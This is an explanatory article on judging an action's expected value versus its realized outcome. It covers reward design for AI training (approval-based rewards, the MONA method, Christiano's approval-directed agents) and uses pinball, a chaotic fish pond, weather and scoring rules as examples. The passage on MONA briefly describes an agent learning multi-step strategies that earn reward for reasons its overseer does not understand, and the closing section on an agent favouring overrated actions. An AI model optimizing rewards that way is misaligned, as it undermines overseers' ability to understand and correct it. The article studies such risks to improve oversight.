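# Judging an action's expected value versus predicting its realized outcome

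## What is the difference between expected value and realized outcome?

The expected value of an action is the average of the values of its possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability given the information available at the time of the action. The realized outcome is what actually happens on that occasion. Because a sensible action can turn out badly and a foolish one can turn out well, the result is a poor measure of how good the decision was. This difference matters in training artificial intelligence (AI), where an overseer (the person, group or system that supplies the reward used to train an agent) can either wait for the result of each action or judge beforehand how good the action is on average.

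A coin lands heads with probability 0.6, and a stranger offers even odds on it. A bettor stakes £10 on heads, and the coin lands tails. The realized outcome is a £10 loss, but the bet was still a good one because its expected value was 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × (−10) = £2, against £0 for walking away. The gap, which is the true difference in expected value between two actions, is £2 in this case.

Luck is the difference between the result and the expected value. Here it is +£8 when the coin lands heads (the bettor wins £10 and the expected value is £2) and −£12 when it lands tails. Weighted by their probabilities, these cancel: 0.6 × 8 − 0.4 × 12 = 0. The variance, which measures scatter, is the average squared distance from the mean, here 0.6 × 64 + 0.4 × 144 = 96. Its square root, the standard deviation, is about £9.80, nearly five times the expected value. One toss therefore gives very little evidence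 about whether the bet was wise. A hundred tosses give much more, because the standard deviation of an average shrinks with the square root of the number of trials, here to about £0.98.

Bias is the part of an estimate's error that remains after averaging over many estimates. Suppose a friend of the bettor believes that the coin lands heads 65 percent of the time, and so values the bet at £3, which is £1 too high. Her answer varies with her mood, from £2.60 one day to £3.40 another, but it averages £3. Averaging many of her answers removes this noise but leaves the £1 error, which is her bias.

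Her bias does no harm here, since she still prefers betting to walking away. A second friend who puts the chance of heads at 0.45 values the bet at −£1, a bias of −£3, and would turn it down. The choice between two actions is affected by the differential bias, the difference between a judge's biases on them. A judge who overrates every option by £5 still ranks them all correctly. The second friend chooses wrongly because they underrate the bet by £3 but value walking away correctly, and the bet is only £2 better than walking away.

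### Rewards from results and rewards from judgment

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains an agent by trial and error. The agent observes the state of its surroundings, takes an action and receives a numerical reward. Training then makes actions that earned high rewards more likely. People have to decide how the reward is calculated, but they don't have to show the agent the right action.

Usually the agent acts many times in a row, and an early action may bring reward only later. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, Google DeepMind, 2025) writes the ordinary RL objective as the immediate reward plus the expected sum of future rewards, each of which may be shrunk by a discount factor for every step of delay. With a discount factor of 0.9, a reward of 1 that arrives three steps later adds 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729 to the value of acting now. Ordinary RL thus already aims at an expected value.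 The agent tries actions and learns from the realized rewards, and over enough trials the luck averages out.

An outcome-based reward is computed from the realized outcome. An approval-based reward is the overseer's judgment of how good the action is, made without seeing the outcome. An example from the debate over Richard Ngo's 2020 essay against short-sighted training shows the difference. After an agent sends an email, the overseer can rate it immediately, or give it zero for now and a high or low reward later, once the reply makes clearer how good the email was. If the overseer waits, the training procedure attributes the later reward to the email.

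Suppose the email asks a supplier for a £400 refund, the supplier agrees one time in four, and sending it costs £20 in staff time and goodwill. The expected value is 0.25 × 400 − 20 = £80, so the agent should send such emails. An overseer who waits for the reply will score the email +380 a quarter of the time and −20 the rest of the time, penalizing a sensible decision in three cases out of four. An overseer who rates the email immediately could give it about 80 every time, if they know roughly how often suppliers agree.

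The two rewards differ in the information they use, and timing matters only because it affects what information is available. An overseer might wait for the supplier's reply and then rate the email as a single action. This looks like approval, but it is an outcome-based reward because the reply affects the rating, and the supplier's mood that morning affected the reply.

### Approval-directed agents

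*Approval directed agents* (Christiano, 2014) is a standard statement of the idea of steering an agent by approval alone. Christiano imagines a human, Hugh, and an agent, Arthur. For every available action, Arthur estimates the rating Hugh would give it if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Hugh need not rate anything, because Arthur predicts the ratings. In a later restatement, *Abstract approval-direction*, the agent picks whatever its operator would consider a good action "upon reflection".

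Christiano ties approval to expected value by advising Hugh to give the higher rating to whichever action he expects to have better consequences. He uses the example of a bridge to show what can go wrong otherwise. Arthur thinks the bridge has a 1 percent chance of collapsing under him, and that Hugh knows for certain whether it will. Suppose Hugh always gives 1 to the action that is in fact best and 0 to everything else. Driving across then has an expected rating of 0.99, because it is 99 percent likely to be the best action, so Arthur drives. But suppose a collapse is a loss of 1,000 and a detour is a loss of 1 (these numbers are again invented). Driving across then has an expected loss of 10, so the detour is much better. Arthur chooses the worse action because Hugh's ratings don't reflect how much worse a collapse is than a detour.

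Christiano suggests two fixes. Hugh can give the top rating to the action that was best *ex ante*, meaning before anyone knew the outcome, or he can scale his ratings to the stakes, so that driving onto a bridge that collapses gets a very low one. Christiano thinks Hugh should probably do both.

An approval-directed agent in this sense may still use results. Christiano lists "the benefit of hindsight" among the resources that Hugh could hypothetically use, along with powerful computers and many assistants. Approval-based reward as defined above is narrower and is most similar to the method that Farquhar and colleagues propose.

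### The MONA objective

MONA stands for Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval. "Myopic" means that training looks only at the reward for the current step and passes nothing back from later ones, as if the discount factor were zero. An agent trained this way would have no reason to do anything whose benefit comes later, so Farquhar and colleagues put the foresight into the reward. In state s, the agent takes the action a that maximizes

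rᴵ(s, a) + rᴬ(s, a)

where rᴵ is the immediate reward and rᴬ is the approval: the overseer's estimate of how far the action improves future prospects. David Lindner, a co-author, explained the split in an interview with the podcast host Daniel Filan. The immediate reward mostly evaluates outcomes, and for intermediate steps it is often zero because the agent has not achieved anything yet. Approval covers the long-term effect of those steps. In the email case rᴵ might be the £20 cost of writing, and rᴬ the £100 that the overseer expects a request of this kind to bring in.

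Farquhar and colleagues do not base approval on observed results, because doing so would give the agent an incentive to work over several steps toward a result that scores well for reasons the overseer does not understand. If approval depends on the overseer's own prediction instead, a step earns reward only to the extent that the overseer can see why it would help.

That argument is about safety, and it would hold even if luck played no part in results. Whether approval also avoids the noise in results is a separate question, but the two are easy to confuse because ignoring the result serves both purposes. The range of ways to build an approval signal shows the difference. In the safest version that Farquhar and colleagues list, the overseer predicts how it would finish the task itself after the agent's action. In a looser version, which they expect will often be the right choice, the overseer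 predicts how useful the action is, assuming the agent carries on. The next options are to delegate to a stronger predictor, such as a prediction market, and then to run simulations in which the overseer or the agent plays out the rest of the task. In the least safe version, the overseer carries out the rest of the task for real and computes the reward from what happened, which is ordinary RL.

An overseer could remove nearly all the luck from a reward by running a good simulator a thousand times and averaging the scores. But the agent would still be rewarded for any trick that worked in the simulator, whether or not the overseer understood it. A reward with little noise can therefore still be unsafe. Excluding outcomes from a reward also doesn't ensure that it is accurate.

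### Two equations and a claim

The vocabulary so far fits into two lines:

outcome = expected value + luck

approval = expected value + bias + judge's noise

For an action a, the outcome is Y(a) = μ(a) + L(a) and the approval is A(a) = μ(a) + b(a) + ε(a), where μ(a) is the expected value, L(a) the luck, b(a) the bias and ε(a) the noise in the overseer's judgment. Luck and noise both average zero, luck by definition because μ(a) is the mean outcome. If two actions have a gap Δ in expected value and a differential bias D, their approvals differ on average by Δ + D. The overseer therefore ranks them wrongly on average when D has the opposite sign from Δ and is larger in size.

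The great advantage of outcomes in this scheme is that they have no bias term. Nobody needs to know beforehand that the coin lands heads 60 percent of the time, because enough tosses will reveal it and would eventually correct both of the bettor's friends. This holds only if the reward measures the outcome's value faithfully, since a badly chosen measure adds its own bias. Approval doesn't correct itself in this way, and it benefits from ignoring luck only if the overseer's bias and noise are small enough.

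A recent method for training language models shows the advantage of rewarding expected value under the most favourable conditions. *Amortizing Sequential Experimental Design in Reasoning LLMs* (2026) describes models that choose experiments and earn reward for the information they gain. Earlier work by Blau and colleagues (2022) computed that reward from the result an experiment happened to give. In the newer setting, a program can go through every possible result and its probability, so the reward can be the average over all of them. This averaging, called Rao-Blackwellization, lowers the reward's variance by construction because it removes the luck of the individual result, and it does so without human judgment. An overseer who rates an email has no such list of results and must estimate the possible replies and their probabilities from experience, which can introduce bias.

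Bias can also be large where there is hardly any luck. In the second game of its 2016 match against the champion Lee Sedol, the Go program AlphaGo played a move, the thirty-seventh, that at first looked like a blunder and later turned out to be brilliant. Farquhar and colleagues write that a human overseer could not have predicted how advantageous it was, and that an agent trained with MONA would find such a move difficult or impossible to learn. Go has no dice or hidden cards, so if an overseer would have rated the move poorly, the cause would have been an error of judgment. How poorly an overseer would have rated it is debatable. Filan, who follows computer Go closely, points out that Lee thought hard about the move when he came back to the board. He says commentators found it unusual but did not think it a blunder, though they could not see why it was the best move.

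Some processes are inherently unpredictable. The standard example is chaos, in which small differences in a system's starting state grow exponentially. The claim at issue is that this kind of unpredictability increases the luck term but doesn't necessarily affect the bias term. If so, a more unpredictable world makes outcome-based rewards noisier, but an overseer who judges averages can still judge them as well as before.

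The bet makes the claim somewhat plausible. If the stake rises to £100 and the chance of heads falls to 0.51, the expected value is still 0.51 × 100 − 0.49 × 100 = £2, but the standard deviation grows about tenfold, to roughly £100. Someone who knows the chance of heads values the new bet as accurately as the old one. The qualification "need not" matters, though, because higher stakes can multiply an error that unpredictability did not create. The first friend, who overestimates the chance of heads by five percentage points, was £1 out on the old bet and is £10 out on the new one. An overseer's bias stays small in a volatile setting only if the errors in the probabilities are small, or if they affect the rival actions about equally and cancel in the comparison.

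The claim seems likely to fail in two kinds of case, even for a careful overseer. In the first, the distribution of outcomes has a heavy tail, meaning that extreme outcomes are common enough to contribute much of the mean or the variance. If the original £10 bet also carried a 1 in 10,000 chance of losing a further £50,000, its expected value would fall by £5, from +£2 to −£3. A series of a hundred bets would contain no such loss about 99 times in 100, so an overseer who relied on the results would usually conclude that the bet was worth taking. An overseer who rounded the tiny probability down to zero would reach the same conclusion.

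The other is the unmodelled consequence, an effect of an action that the overseer's estimate leaves out. Suppose the refund email irritates the supplier, who doesn't mention it but six months later declines to renew a contract worth far more than £400. An overseer who never thought of the contract approves the email, overestimating its expected value by the whole expected loss, and repeating the judgment won't reveal the mistake. Waiting for the supplier's reply would not have helped either, because it came months before the damage.

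## What does chaos make unpredictable, and what stays predictable?

Chaos makes detailed forecasts of a system fail after a fairly short time, but it often leaves the system's averages predictable. How often the system is in each of its possible states may not depend on where it started, even when a forecast is no better than a guess. An overseer who judges actions by their expected value needs these frequencies and can often do without the forecast.

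### Error growth in a game of pinball

In *You Can't Predict a Game of Pinball*, Heninger (2023) calculates how errors grow on an idealized pinball table. He wrote it for AI Impacts, which researches the future of AI, as part of an investigation into whether chaos limits what even a very intelligent machine could do. Three disks, each with a radius of 2 cm, stand in a triangle on a flat, frictionless surface, with neighbouring disks at least 5 cm apart. A ball bounces between them without losing speed, and the aim is to keep it there as long as possible.

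Two balls approach a disk of radius R on parallel paths a tiny distance d apart. Because the disk is round, they hit it at points where the surface directions differ by an angle of at least d/R. A ball leaves a surface at the same angle at which it arrived, so tilting the surface turns the ball's path by twice the tilt. The two paths therefore diverge by an angle of at least 2d/R, and by the time the balls have crossed the gap L to the next disk, they are at least 2Ld/R apart. With L = 5 and R = 2, this is 5d.

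Each bounce therefore multiplies the error by at least five. After 12 bounces, an error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ m, grows by a factor of at least 5¹², or about 244 million, to at least 2.4 cm. That is more than the radius of a disk, so if one ball hits the centre of a disk, the other misses it. Measuring the ball's position more precisely than this would not help much, because Heisenberg's uncertainty principle means that its velocity would become less certain, which would spoil the forecast after a similar number of bounces.

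Better instruments and better models extend forecasts only slowly, because they reduce the starting error but the error still grows exponentially. Heninger allows that a superintelligence might outpredict people after eight bounces. Getting from eight bounces to twelve takes a starting measurement 5⁴ = 625 times as precise. The length of a useful forecast also depends on the forecaster. Gilpin (2023), in *Large-scale statistical forecasting models reassess the unpredictability of chaotic systems*, compared 24 forecasting methods on 135 chaotic systems. He objects to treating "chaotic" and "unpredictable" as synonyms, since large machine-learning models can learn a surprising amount from long records of such a system.

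### Does an unpredictable game limit the player?

Heninger also argues, more contentiously, that chaos limits players' skill because they can't plan a consistently good strategy if they can't predict what will happen. He says professionals catch the ball on a flipper, aim it at a ramp that scores well and returns it to the flippers, and keep it away from the parts of the table where its motion is chaotic.

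Critics objected that the idealized game has no player, so the 12-bounce limit applies to someone who launches the ball and then only watches. It doesn't limit the score of someone who can keep intervening. A commenter on the version of *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, another essay from the same investigation, posted on the forum LessWrong similarly argued that an expert player keeps the machine in states where the player's actions still work, and that intelligence is largely a matter of steering events toward intended results.

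The critics seem right about this step, although Heninger's calculation is correct. A player who can correct the ball's path after each bounce faces only one fivefold increase in the error at a time. AI Impacts' *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023) concedes much of the point. It says people can sometimes redesign a system to remove the chaos, make the chaos irrelevant to what they care about, or control which chaotic pattern occurs. Controlling the weather, for example by seeding clouds, would require adjusting the inputs daily as new errors grew.

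The professionals' style of play is encouraging for an overseer. A coach can correctly tell a novice that catching the ball is better than batting it back among the disks, without knowing where the ball would be ten bounces later in either case.

### A chaotic fish pond

A fish pond shows more exactly what remains predictable. Its stock N changes each year according to the rule

N → 4N(1 − N/K)

where K is the pond's capacity, the largest stock it can hold. A small stock nearly quadruples in a year, while a crowded one runs out of food and crashes. With K = 100, a stock of 20 becomes 4 × 20 × 0.8 = 64. The rule is a toy. It allows fractions of a fish, and nothing matters except last year's stock. If x = N/K is the share of the capacity in use, the rule becomes x → 4x(1 − x), which is a case of the logistic map, a standard example in the study of chaos.

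Suppose the owner counts 20 fish when there are really 21. The rule gives these stocks:

| Year | Forecast from 20 fish | Actual stock from 21 fish | Difference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20.0 | 21.0 | 1.0 |
| 1 | 64.0 | 66.4 | 2.4 |
| 2 | 92.2 | 89.3 | 2.9 |
| 3 | 28.9 | 38.2 | 9.3 |
| 4 | 82.2 | 94.5 | 12.3 |
| 5 | 58.5 | 20.9 | 37.6 |
| 6 | 97.1 | 66.1 | 30.9 |
| 7 | 11.3 | 89.6 | 78.2 |

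The forecast is good for two years, but by the seventh the owner expects a nearly empty pond and finds a nearly full one.

Each year the rule multiplies a small error by about |4 − 8x|, which is zero when the pond is half full and close to four when it is almost empty or almost full. *Characteristic distributions of finite-time Lyapunov exponents* derives the distribution of these yearly factors, which range from near zero to four. Their long-run geometric mean is two, so a small error doubles each year on average. The usual measure of this growth is the Lyapunov exponent, the natural logarithm of the average factor, which *On a generalization of the logistic map* gives as ln 2 for almost every starting stock. Seven doublings make 128, so an error of one fish outgrows a pond of 100 in about seven years. A count a thousand times as accurate would extend the forecast by only ten years, because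 ten doublings make 1,024.

The pond's long-run behaviour is predictable, because mathematicians know its distribution exactly. *Solutions of the Multivariate Inverse Frobenius--Perron Problem* (2021) gives the share of years in which the stock is below a fraction x of capacity as (2/π) arcsin √x. With K = 100, the pond holds fewer than 10 fish in about 20 percent of years, more than 90 in another 20 percent, and between 40 and 60 in only 13 percent. The mean is K/2, or 50 fish, and the variance is K²/8, so the standard deviation is about 35 fish.

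An exact solution of the rule shows why the starting stock stops mattering. If the starting share is written as sin²φ, each year doubles the angle, so the share after n years is sin²(2ⁿφ). An owner who is slightly unsure of the starting stock is also slightly unsure of the angle, and the doublings stretch that uncertainty until it covers many full turns. After that, all directions are almost equally likely. The share equals (1 − cos 2θ)/2, where θ is the angle after the doublings. Over a full turn the cosine averages 0 and its square averages 1/2, so the share has a mean of 1/2 and a variance of 1/4 × 1/2 = 1/8.

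*Invariant density statistical quantifiers and a temperature for the logistic map* (2025) describes the same process in terms of distributions, with repeated applications of the rule turning the starting distribution into this final one. One exception is a pond with exactly 75 fish, which would stay at 75 forever, since 4 × 75 × 0.25 = 75. But even the slightest deviation from 75 doubles every year, so no one could start a real pond at 75 by counting fish and have it stay there.

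The same paper also describes the logistic map at lower growth factors. Replacing the 4 in the rule with 2 makes the stock settle at K/2 from any starting level between empty and full. Once settled, this calm pond holds 50 fish every year, while the chaotic pond's stock varies wildly around an average of 50. The average is therefore equally predictable in both ponds.

### Adding a fish and enlarging the pond

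Suppose the owner can either add a fish now or dig the pond out to raise its capacity from 100 to 110. The owner cares about the stock in year 20 and values it in proportion to the number of fish.

Ponds that start with 20 and 21 fish have effectively unrelated stocks by year 20. The typical difference between them (the square root of the average squared difference) is K/2, or 50 fish, but the extra fish is as likely to lower the stock as to raise it. If the owner's count is uncertain by half a fish either way, twenty doublings stretch the range of possible starting angles to about two thousand full turns. The exact solution then gives an expected stock of 50 in year 20 with or without the extra fish, and the two expected values differ by less than a hundredth of a fish.

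So the process that ruins the forecast also removes the extra fish's effect on the average. In year 1 the fish predictably raises the stock from 64 to about 66. By year 20 nobody can say whether it has raised or lowered the stock, so it no longer affects the expected value. Werndl (2009), in *What Are the New Implications of Chaos for Unpredictability?*, argues that the new and defining consequence of chaos is that all sufficiently distant past events are approximately irrelevant to the probability of any event being predicted. Learning that the pond held 21 fish twenty years ago, rather than 20, leaves the chance of finding it nearly empty today at about 20 percent.

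Digging out the pond is the opposite case. The rule for the share x doesn't contain the capacity K, so the share follows the same distribution in a large pond as in a small one, and the number of fish scales with K. Raising K from 100 to 110 lifts the mean from 50 to 55. An overseer who knows that the rule depends only on the share of capacity in use can conclude that a 10 percent larger pond has a 10 percent larger average stock, without forecasting any pond or knowing the distribution.

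This advantage would be hard to see in individual ponds. The means differ by only 5 fish, while the standard deviation is 35 fish in the smaller pond and 39 in the larger. If an overseer compared one enlarged pond with one ordinary pond in year 20, the enlarged pond would hold fewer fish about 45 times in 100. An overseer would have to watch many ponds to learn from results which action is better, but one who understands the rule could rank the two actions before the digging began.

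The overseer has that advantage only if they have the right rule and understand the effect of whatever the action changes. Changes to the growth factor are harder to judge than changes to the capacity. At a growth factor of 2, the average stock is 50. At 3 the stock settles, though slowly, at two thirds of capacity, or 67. At 4 the average is back to 50. Between 3 and 4 there are narrow ranges where the stock follows a regular cycle instead of varying chaotically. At 3.83, for example, it repeats every three years, at about 16, 50 and 96 fish, and averages 54. An overseer who assumed that faster growth always means more fish would be right about a move from 2 to 3 but wrong about a move from 3 to 4.

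### Weather and climate

Weather shows the same split between forecasts and averages. *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* (Heninger and Johnson, 2023) reports that simulations predict the weather fairly well for a few days, but after about ten days they do worse than a guess based on historical records for the same place. We can predict that London will be warmer in July than in January, but not whether it will rain there on a particular day next July.

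The meteorologist Edward Lorenz, a founder of the study of chaos, called these two tasks predictions of the first and second kind. A prediction of the first kind is a forecast of the sequence of states a system will pass through from a given start. A prediction of the second kind is a forecast of how the system's statistics would change if an outside condition changed. Lorenz (1975) gave the example of a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. Forecasting the pond's stock in year 20 is a prediction of the first kind, and working out the effect of a larger capacity is a prediction of the second kind.

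Lorenz did not think predictions of the second kind answered everything people want to know. He wrote that if carbon dioxide were going to double within a century, people might mainly want to know how the next century's climate would differ from the present one, not how averages over a very long time would depend on the gas. The climate would change somewhat over a century anyway. People would want a prediction of the first kind, but they might lack the skill to make one and have to settle for the second. An overseer can be in the same position. If an action matters mainly for what happens over the next five years, a correct long-run average may be the wrong thing to judge it by.

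Predictions of the second kind can also be difficult. Lorenz (1964) studied an equation with one variable and one adjustable parameter, and asked how the variable's "climatic mean" depended on the parameter. When the variable changed irregularly, exact methods generally failed. A computer could find the mean for any one setting by running the equation for long enough, but working out how the mean changed from one setting to the next took further reasoning. The pond's growth factor raises the same difficulty. Simulation is often a practical way around it, because a simulated pond can have the right average even when every yearly figure is wrong.

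### Systems that can settle into several regimes

All this assumes that the system has a single set of long-run statistics. Lorenz questioned that assumption for the atmosphere in *Climatic Determinism* (1968; abstract reproduced in Science of Doom's *Ghosts of Climates Past Part Two Lorenz*, 2013). He called a system transitive if its governing laws and outside conditions uniquely determine its long-run statistics, as they do for the pond, with rare exceptions. In an intransitive system, two runs under the same laws and conditions can have different averages forever, depending on how each one started.

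Suppose the pond's owner inspects it in year 7 and, if it holds fewer than 25 fish, permanently diverts some of its water to a field, which cuts its capacity from 100 to 60. A pond that passes then averages 50 fish in the long run, and one that fails averages 30. In the table above, the pond that starts with 20 fish has 11 in year 7 and fails, while the pond that starts with 21 has 90 and passes. One extra fish at the start therefore raises the pond's long-run average from 30 to 50.

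The expected value still exists, and an overseer who knows about the inspection can calculate it. According to the formula for the distribution, the stock is below 25 in exactly one year out of three. If the starting count is uncertain by ten fish or so, the chance of failing is close to one in three with or without the extra fish, and the expected long-run stock is about 2/3 × 50 + 1/3 × 30 = 43 fish. No single pond averages 43, however, and a century of records from one pond would give a precise average of either 30 or 50 without showing that the other was possible. The overseer also needs more information than in the original pond, where the long-run average depended only on the rule and the capacity. Here it also depends on a threshold, the date of the inspection and the odds of falling short.

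Heninger and Johnson make the same exception to their claim that the statistics of relatively simple chaotic systems are predictable. Chaos may be multistable, meaning the system can behave in qualitatively different ways depending on how it starts, or non-stationary, meaning its statistics change unpredictably over time. In both cases, they write, reliable prediction of the statistics is impossible too. The two-regime pond suggests that this is slightly too strong for multistable systems. An overseer who knows the regimes and the odds of reaching each can average over them, although few overseers of real systems will know either.

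Lorenz also described an intermediate case that may be harder to notice. An "almost intransitive" system has only one set of statistics in the very long run, but its averages differ from one long finite period to another. A 1970 passage quoted in Iowa State University's *Climate Predictability* describes equations whose solutions behave one way for an extended time, then switch more or less abruptly to another mode for just as long. An overseer with thirty years of records from such a system might see a stable average and judge actions by it until the system switched.

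It is uncertain how common such systems are outside equations. Lorenz came to doubt that the atmosphere, oceans and land together form an intransitive system. In *Can chaos and intransitivity lead to interannual variability?*, he argued that the seasons prevent it. Under constant summer heating, the air might settle into either of two lasting patterns. But the changing heat of autumn and winter would break up whichever pattern had formed, and the other might develop the following summer, particularly after a chaotic winter. Chaos would then make one summer unlike the next and stop either pattern from becoming permanent.

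## When does unpredictability add variance but no bias?

Unpredictable outcomes make an overseer's estimates look less accurate when compared with single results, but the estimates may be no worse. The spread of outcomes adds the same amount to every judge's measured error and doesn't affect which action is better. It can still cause bias, even when no outcome is extreme, if the overseer calculates the value of the average outcome instead of the average value of the outcomes, reports the most likely or median outcome instead of the mean, or trusts the highest of many noisy ratings.

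### Splitting the error

The usual measure of an estimate's accuracy is its mean squared error, the average squared distance between the estimate and whatever we compare it with. In the notation used earlier, the outcome is Y = μ + L and the approval is A = μ + b + ε, so the two differ by b + ε − L. Luck (L) and the judge's noise (ε) both average zero, and an overseer who hasn't seen the outcome can't have noise that follows the luck. When we square the difference and average it, the cross terms therefore vanish:

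average of (A − Y)² = Var(L) + b² + Var(ε)

The first term is the variance of the outcomes. The other two add up to the estimate's mean squared error, which is its average squared distance from the true expected value.

For the £10 bet on the biased coin, the outcome variance was 96. A judge who always gives the correct value of £2 has a mean squared error of 96 against the results, which is the lowest anyone can get without knowing how the coin will land. The friend whose answers are 40p above or below £3 has an error of 96 + 1 + 0.16 = 97.16, and the friend who says −£1 has an error of 96 + 9 = 105.

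An overseer who expects 55 fish where the true average is 50 has a mean squared error of 25 in the calm pond and 1,250 + 25 = 1,275 in the chaotic one. The overseer's squared bias is 25 in both ponds, and the other 1,250 is the variance of the chaotic pond's outcomes.

The formula fails if the judge sees the result before judging, because the judge's noise is then correlated with luck. A judge who reported each outcome would have zero error but tell the agent nothing about expected value. A large outcome variance also makes it hard for an audit to distinguish good judges from bad ones. With a £100 stake on the coin and a 51 percent chance of heads, a perfect judge would have a mean squared error of 9,996, and a judge who was always £1 too high would have one of 9,997.

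### What decides a ranking

An overseer mostly needs to know which of two actions is better. Their approvals differ by Δ + D plus the difference between two draws of the judge's noise, where Δ is the gap and D the differential bias. The luck L appears nowhere in this sum. If the noise is normally distributed and independent for the two actions, with standard deviation s, the chance of ranking them wrongly is

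Φ(−(Δ + D) / (s√2))

where Φ(z) is the share of a normal distribution that lies below a point z standard deviations from its mean.

Digging out the pond raised the average stock by 5 fish. Suppose the overseer's rating of each pond is right on average but varies with a standard deviation of 2 fish. The overseer will then rank the ponds wrongly about 4 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for someone who looks at one pond of each kind in year 20. Larger swings in the stock would move the 45 percent closer to 50 but would not change the 4 percent. If the overseer underrated the larger pond by 3 fish on average, their error rate would rise to 24 percent. If they underrated it by 7 fish, the error rate would be 76 percent, and averaging many ratings would push it toward 100 percent by removing the noise that sometimes produced the right ranking.

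In a correction to their paper *The Optimizer's Curse*, the decision analysts Smith and Winkler (2007) give the chance that a judge with unbiased, independent ratings picks the best of three actions whose true values are evenly spaced. The chance is 33 percent when the three values are equal, 73 percent when neighbouring values differ by one standard deviation of the noise in the ratings, and 92 percent when they differ by two.

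Errors that affect all the options equally cancel out when the options are compared, but so does any insight that applies equally to all of them. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) had the language model GPT-5 rate four answers to each of 5,000 questions people had asked chatbots. Its ratings correlated at 0.47 with a set of reference scores across all the answers, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same question. Choosing the top-rated answer achieved 21 percent of the improvement over a random choice that a perfect choice would have. Much of the model's agreement with the reference scores was about which questions got good answers in general, which doesn't help in choosing between answers to the same question.

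Some of the failure came from coarse scoring, since two thirds of the comparisons were ties. In a separate test with pairs of answers, asking the model directly which was better raised the captured improvement from 21 to 61 percent. These figures measure agreement with the reference scores, which may contain errors.

### Valuing the average instead of averaging the values

So far the pond's value has been proportional to the number of fish. Suppose instead that the owner charges anglers for each fish they catch. Twice as many fish attract twice as many anglers, and each angler catches twice as much, so income grows with the square of the stock. With x = N/K as before, a pond earns x² times what a full one would. If a full pond earns £1,000 a year, a half-full one earns £250. A neighbour offers to rent the pond for a fixed £300.

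The average of a square is the square of the average plus the variance. For the chaotic pond this is 1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8, so the pond earns £375 a year on average. The owner may instead reason that the pond is half full on average and so earns £250 on average, which undervalues the fishing by £125. The owner knows the rent exactly, and fishing earns only £75 a year more than the rent on average, so this error leads the owner to accept the rent, which is the worse option.

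The same reasoning would have been correct for the calm pond, which always holds 50 fish, and the owner should take the rent. When the number of fish varies, unpredictability does create bias. As a fraction of a full pond's income, the bias equals the variance of x, which is 0.125.

The general rule is Jensen's inequality. If the payoff curve bends upward, as x² does, the value of the average outcome is below the average value. If it bends downward, as when each extra fish is worth less than the last, the shortcut of valuing the average outcome gives too high a figure. With a payoff of √x, the chaotic pond's true average is 2/π, or about 0.64, while the shortcut gives √0.5, or about 0.71. An owner who relied on the shortcut would wrongly turn down a guaranteed payoff of 0.67. The shortcut is safe when the payoff is a straight line, which is why average stocks were enough to show that digging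 out the pond was worth more than adding a fish.

To avoid the error, the overseer needs to know something about the spread of outcomes as well as their average, though a rough idea can be enough. Suppose the owner imagines a typical bad year with 14.6 fish and a typical good year with 85.4, each standing for half of all years. The incomes are about £21 and £729, which average £375. Two scenarios won't always give the exact answer, but working out the income in even a few scenarios and then averaging those incomes avoids most of the error.

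### Reporting the likeliest or the middle outcome

A project has a 10 percent chance of producing 100 and otherwise produces nothing, so its expected value is 0.1 × 100 = 10. Its most likely outcome and its median outcome are both 0. An overseer who scores the project by what will probably happen gives it a 0 and prefers a sure 5, which is half as good. The same overseer scores the refund email at −£20, because most suppliers refuse, although its expected value is £80.

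If an action has only one possible outcome, the mean, the median and the most likely value are the same, so it doesn't matter which one the overseer reports. When the outcome is uncertain, they can differ. The chaotic pond's mean and median are both 50 fish, but its most likely stocks are close to 0 and 100. The median fishing income is £250, so an owner who reports the median undervalues the fishing just as much as one who takes the shortcut.

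People don't necessarily report the mean unless someone asks for it. Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, quotes a warning by Engelberg, Manski and Williams that forecasters who are simply asked to "predict" may give their mean, median or most likely value. He adds that the method of scoring matters too. A forecaster who wants a good score will adapt the report to the scoring rule, the formula used to grade it once the outcome is known.

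For the project with a 10 percent chance of 100, a report of 10 has an average squared error of 0.9 × 10² + 0.1 × 90² = 900. A report of 0 has an average squared error of 0.1 × 100² = 1,000. The extra 100 is the square of its bias, since it is 10 below the expected value. But if we use absolute error, the distance between report and outcome, a report of 10 has an average error of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 90 = 18, and a report of 0 has an average error of 10. Raising the report from 0 to 1 moves it further from the outcome nine times in ten and closer once, so the best report is the median, which is 0 here. Squared error gives more weight to large misses, and the best report under it is the mean.

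Gneiting shows how much this can matter with a simulated asset whose value is the square of a randomly varying quantity that averages zero. Its value is usually small and now and then large, and by his formula it averages 1 in the long run. A statistician knows the true mean for each day and reports it. An optimist always says 5, and a pessimist always says 0.05. Over 100,000 forecasts, they scored as follows:

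| Forecaster | Mean squared error | Mean absolute error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Statistician | 5.07 | 0.97 |
| Optimist | 22.73 | 4.35 |
| Pessimist | 7.61 | 0.96 |

The pessimist ignores all the information about the day and forecasts one twentieth of the long-run average, yet narrowly beats the statistician under absolute error. An organization that selected its overseers by absolute error would therefore prefer the pessimist. Absolute percentage error, which divides each error by the outcome, favours low forecasts even more strongly. In this simulation, the best forecast under it is as close to zero as possible. In one survey of businesses that Gneiting tabulates, 52 percent used absolute percentage error and 10 percent used squared error.

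Squared error is not the only rule that elicits the mean. Savage proved in 1971 that, under mild conditions, the rules that do so are those of the form

S(r, y) = φ(y) − φ(r) − φ′(r)(y − r)

where r is the report, y the outcome, φ any curve that bends upward and φ′ its slope. Choosing φ(r) = r² gives (y − r)², the squared error. Gneiting recommends either telling forecasters the scoring rule in advance or telling them which quantity to report and then using a rule that suits it. For an overseer, this means asking what an action would be worth on average over many similar cases, and grading the answers by squared error or another rule of this form.

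### Picking the winner from many noisy ratings

Even if the overseer makes neither of these mistakes and each action's rating is right on average, an agent that always takes the highest-rated action will tend to pick one the overseer has overrated.

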